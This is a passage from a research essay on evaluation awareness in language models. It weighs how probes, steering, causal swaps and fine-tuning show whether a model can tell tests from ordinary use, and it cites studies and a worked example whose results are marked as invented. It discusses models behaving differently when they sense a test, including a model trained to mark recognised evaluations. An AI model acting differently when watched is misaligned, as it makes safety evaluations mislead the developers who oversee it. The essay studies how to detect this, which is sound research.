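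The inference therefore needs the meaning of absence, among the four, that is defined by probes, and the class of probes must be at least as powerful as the rest of the network. The failure of a linear probe is too weak a condition, and a complete lack of information is too rare to rely on.

The bound covers only how a model behaves in tests. A model that can't tell whether it is in a test might still prefer plans that lead to fewer tests. To rule that out, the researcher has to repeat the search on texts about tests, such as pairs of plan descriptions that differ only in whether somebody will examine the result.

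### A cruder concept can pick out the same cases

Suppose a rigid benchmark format appears in 90 per cent of a developer's tests and 5 per cent of ordinary conversations. A model that has no concept of a test, but is careful only when it sees that format, will be careful in 90 per cent of tests and 5 per cent of ordinary conversations. Its test results will mislead the developer almost as badly as those of a model that recognises tests.

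Some models do seem to rely on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, whether conversations came from tests. An instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters scored an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, but only 0.508 on prompts that varied format and purpose independently. It labelled nearly everything in a benchmark format as a test, including ordinary requests rewritten that way. The researcher David Demitri Africa warns that training can produce this reliance on purpose or by accident, because rewarding a model for behaving differently in tests may teach it the behaviour without teaching it to infer that it is being tested.

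The narrow conclusion still holds despite this objection, because a model that responds to format has no goal about tests as such. Its behaviour should also change when the developer writes tests in a casual style, which would expose its reliance on format. But the missing concept does not establish that test results are a fair guide to ordinary use. Carefully matched prompts can show that the concept is missing by removing the cues that a cruder goal would use, so the researcher also has to compare behaviour on the developer's real tests and on real conversations. In the example, format alone identifies tests with 92.5 per cent accuracy, so the bound allows a difference of 85 points.

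### A concept assembled from the prompt

One reader of Byrnes's argument objected that people can value things they have never encountered. Someone who has played a sport but never heard of football can imagine a new game and form an opinion about it. The reader was unsure how many basic concepts this requires, or whether the question is well defined.

A language model can similarly assemble a concept from a definition in its prompt or from reasoning steps that it writes out. A prompt can also supply a fact that the model has not inferred. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the mark "§" in its answer whenever it recognises a test. The model used the mark in 5 per cent of its answers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and in 94 per cent when the system prompt also described the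 interaction as an evaluation.

Byrnes's mechanism can accommodate this, because value attaches to whatever thought is active, including an assembled thought while it lasts. But the objection means researchers can't infer a model's possible goals from its stored concepts alone. They should also define the concept in the prompt, let the model reason about it, and probe the activations that follow. If a weak model still fails to draw the distinction, that is stronger evidence than a failure without this help. If a model with fixed weights needs the definition every time, it can't act on the concept in conversations that don't include it.

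### A concept that arrives later

A finding that a network lacks a concept applies only to the checkpoint tested. A critic of Wheaton's ordering argument describes how a model's goal might change later in training. The model first learns a decent version of what the trainers want and pursues it. Its understanding of the world then improves until it could perform well in training to serve almost any long-term goal. Many goals now score as well as the original one, and training may move the model towards one of them.

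Wheaton replies that a model could perform just as well in training as a means to its original goal, so nothing in training would favor replacing that goal. Adjusting an existing goal is also a smaller change than building a new one. Tests for concepts cannot settle this disagreement, which is about how training changes goals. They can show which concept the model learned first and how much more training it would need to learn a missing one. If the inference from a missing concept to a missing goal is meant to hold through later training, the concept must therefore also be slow to learn.

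A model's output is a poor guide to when the model acquired a concept. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, gave 444 harmful or adversarial prompts to checkpoints of an open model with 32 billion parameters. At the end of pre-training, about 1.2 per cent of its readable chains of reasoning mentioned that the prompt might be a test. Training on example responses raised the rate, training on preferences between responses lowered it sharply, and reinforcement learning then raised it by about half.

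Much of this may reflect how the model learned to write responses. On a shared set of safety prompts, 21 per cent of the example responses mentioned a possible test, compared with 8 per cent of the preferred responses in the next stage. At the first checkpoint, the model could not write reasoning in the required format. Heidari and colleagues found that probes already separated tests from conversations in the pre-trained versions of the same model family.

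### A concept that no goal uses

The opposite mistake is to infer that a model has a goal because the corresponding concept can be decoded from it. Another of Wheaton's critics points out that the part of a model that predicts the world could represent the trainers' aim perfectly while the part that approves plans does not use it. Predicting text about people requires representing what they want, whether or not the model pursues it.

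In the six models that Heidari and colleagues studied, a prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The strongest correlation at any layer was below 0.19, and in four of the models it was no higher than for random directions. But pushing the activations along the probe's direction made several models mention being tested more often, so the direction can affect what a model writes.

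Even a clear effect on behaviour does not show that a model has a goal. Nayan and colleagues pushed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's activations along a direction that separates tests from ordinary use, at three layers at once. Pushing towards "test" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and random directions had no such effect. A model that wanted to impress examiners should have refused more often. To show that a model has a goal, researchers would have to find it choosing different actions in different situations because each leads to the same result.

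### Disuse is weaker than inability

A claim about behaviour is less demanding than the claim about probes. If removing the concept does not change the model's behaviour, we can conclude that the model has no goal that depends on the concept, but only for the inputs and behaviours tested, and only until training changes the model.

An experiment by Donnelly and colleagues shows the difference. Before they trained Qwen3.5-27B, it could already recognise tests, and it noted that the question seemed like a test in 34.5 per cent of its reasoning on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. But it did not associate the mark "§" with tests, so erasing everything it represented about tests would have had no particular effect on its use of the mark. The team then trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add "§" when they believe they are being evaluated, followed by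 examples whose reasoning had been edited to remove talk of tests. After this training, when the system prompt identified it as one of those models, it put the mark in 99.7 per cent of its MMLU answers and 14.8 per cent of its answers in ordinary chats.

The training taught the model to use a distinction it already made in a new way. A model that couldn't make the distinction would have had to learn it first.

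### What probes have found in open models

The most capable models have the concept of being evaluated, so only weaker models and earlier checkpoints might lack it. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked after an interaction, identified 45.5 per cent of evaluations, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted less often than Opus 4.5, at a rate of 2.3 per cent compared with 11.0 per cent. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* cites Anthropic's report that such unprompted remarks became more common during the training of Opus 4.5.

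In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) provided a method that several later studies copied. They averaged the difference in activations between contrasting answers to questions such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated. They used the resulting direction to sort 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from ordinary use. In Llama-3.3-70B, the direction had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters, and 0.517 for a random direction.

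Size is an unreliable guide to the result. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scores rose smoothly across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, after leaving out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included them among 11 models and found no smooth trend. These are five of the results, with the accuracy of each model when asked directly:

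| Model | Parameters | Best probe (AUROC) | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 51% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 48% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 59% |

The larger Gemma model has the lowest probe score of the 11 models. But when Nayan and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of it to classify transcripts, its AUROC of 0.693 was among the best of their 37 models.

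The high score for the smallest model in the table is also hard to interpret. Nayan and colleagues got a similar score, 0.860, from an instruction-tuned version, although models with up to 2 billion parameters were near chance at classifying transcripts. Both studies chose the best layer using the same data they scored it on. With 400 prompts, luck alone would raise the best of 25 independent layers to about 0.56, so it can't explain 0.86. Surface differences between the two kinds of prompt might explain part of it, but probes of ten Gemma models still scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on prompts that varied format and purpose independently. Anyone claiming that a finished 1-billion-parameter model lacks the concept would have to explain such scores.

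The probes may also track something other than what a model recognises. Donnelly and colleagues used their model's marks to label individual conversations, then tested ten linear probes and two other kinds of method fitted to the original Qwen model, but none reliably recovered the marks. Probes can therefore separate two collections of prompts without showing which individual conversations a model takes to be tests.

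### A worked case

The example below is invented, except where it names a study. A developer has a chat model with 400 million parameters and 24 layers. They want to know whether it could have had a goal about tests at step 40,000 of its 200,000 pre-training steps.

Before measuring anything, the researcher defines a test as a conversation in which the sender wants to measure the model and has no other use for the answer. The claim that the model lacks this concept has three parts: activations at step 40,000 improve a probe's accuracy by less than 5 points over surface features, whether a conversation is a test changes the model's refusal rate by less than 3 points, and the model needs more than 1,000 labelled examples to learn the distinction.

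The labels cover 18,000 conversations, divided equally among the four combinations of test or ordinary use and benchmark or casual format, as in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*. The clue to whether a conversation is a test is always in its meaning. One sender writes, "I have the answer key here and want to see how you do", and another, "I have lost the answer key and want to see how you do it." A classifier given only word counts, length and punctuation is right 52 per cent of the time, and a large model given the whole conversation is right 91 per cent of the time. The limit of 5 points is therefore about an eighth of the 39-point gap between them.

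The researcher fits probes on 12,000 conversations. The probes read every layer, both at single tokens and averaged over tokens. They include linear probes, small nonlinear probes and retrained copies of the remaining layers. Some use other descriptions of the concept, such as "the sender already knows the answer" or "someone will score this". The researcher selects the best probe on 3,000 validation conversations and scores it once on 3,000 test conversations, as *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) does to select the best layer in networks trained on brain recordings.

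The chosen probe, combined with the surface features, is right 53 per cent of the time, a gain of 1.0 point with a 95 per cent upper limit of 2.3. The same search on 20 untrained copies gives an average gain of 0.6 points, so training has added almost nothing that these probes can detect.

The procedure does well on two positive controls. It gains 32 points on a 30-billion-parameter model, and it finds a planted signal worth 5 points in 19 of 20 runs. It does less well on a third control, a model trained to mark the tests it recognises. The probe's scores predict that model's marks with an AUROC of only 0.70, so the procedure could miss some conversations that a model treats as tests, and the researcher can't rely on probes alone.

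For the causal test, the researcher swaps the clue sentence and keeps the rest of the conversation the same, including a borderline request at the end. This changes the refusal rate by 0.1 points more than swapping an irrelevant sentence does, with an upper limit of 1.0. Patching activations between the two versions has no larger effect, even at three layers at once. The researcher tests several layers together because Nayan and colleagues found that steering three layers clearly affected how models classified transcripts, while steering one barely did. In the 30-billion-parameter model, swapping the clue changes the refusal rate by 7 points.

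Fine-tuning then measures how much training the checkpoint needs to learn the concept. The checkpoint needs 3,000 examples to reach 80 per cent accuracy on new conversations, and untrained copies have not reached it after 20,000. The checkpoint has learned English and the copies have not, so this comparison alone can't show whether the checkpoint has a head start on the concept itself. The researcher therefore also teaches the checkpoint a similar distinction that nothing in its training rewarded, whether the sender plans to read the answer aloud. This takes 2,800 examples, so the checkpoint has no measurable head start in learning the concept of a test.

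Finally, the researcher repeats everything at later checkpoints, fitting new probes each time. Reusing one probe would be risky because the direction it relies on can change during training. In the two OLMo models that Heidari and colleagues followed, the direction from the pre-trained version had a cosine similarity of only 0.72 or 0.83 with the later ones. For such a study, a researcher could use *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, in which the group cbai-eval-awareness published copies of a model from the first 100 steps of fine-tuning.

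| Network (invented results) | Gain from activations | Change in refusals | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 40,000 | 1.0 points | 0.1 points | 3,000 |
| Step 80,000 | 3.9 points | 0.3 points | 900 |
| Step 200,000 | 14 points | 0.4 points | 60 |
| After instruction training | 21 points | 5 points | 20 |
| Larger model | 32 points | 7 points | 10 |

At step 40,000, all three parts of the claim hold. They still hold when the prompt explains what a test is, which raises the gain to only 1.6 points. The researcher can report that the checkpoint probably had no goal that depended on telling tests from ordinary conversations like these. Given the third control, the checkpoint may still have recognized tests in a few rare situations.

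At step 80,000, the gain is clearly above zero and its upper limit is 5.2 points, so the result is undecided. The checkpoint also learns the distinction from fewer than 1,000 examples, so the claim as a whole fails.

A purely behavioural test would mislead at step 200,000. Whether a conversation is a test affects the model's refusals hardly more than it did at step 40,000, but probes can now detect the distinction, and 60 examples are enough to train the model to report it. The developer can say that the model was not using the concept in these conversations, but cannot say that it was unable to have a goal about tests.

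At step 40,000, the model refuses 12 percentage points more often on the developer's own benchmarks than in ordinary chats. The difference also appears when the researcher rewrites ordinary requests in a benchmark format. The benchmarks therefore overstate how often the model would refuse in ordinary use, even though this checkpoint lacks the concept of a test.
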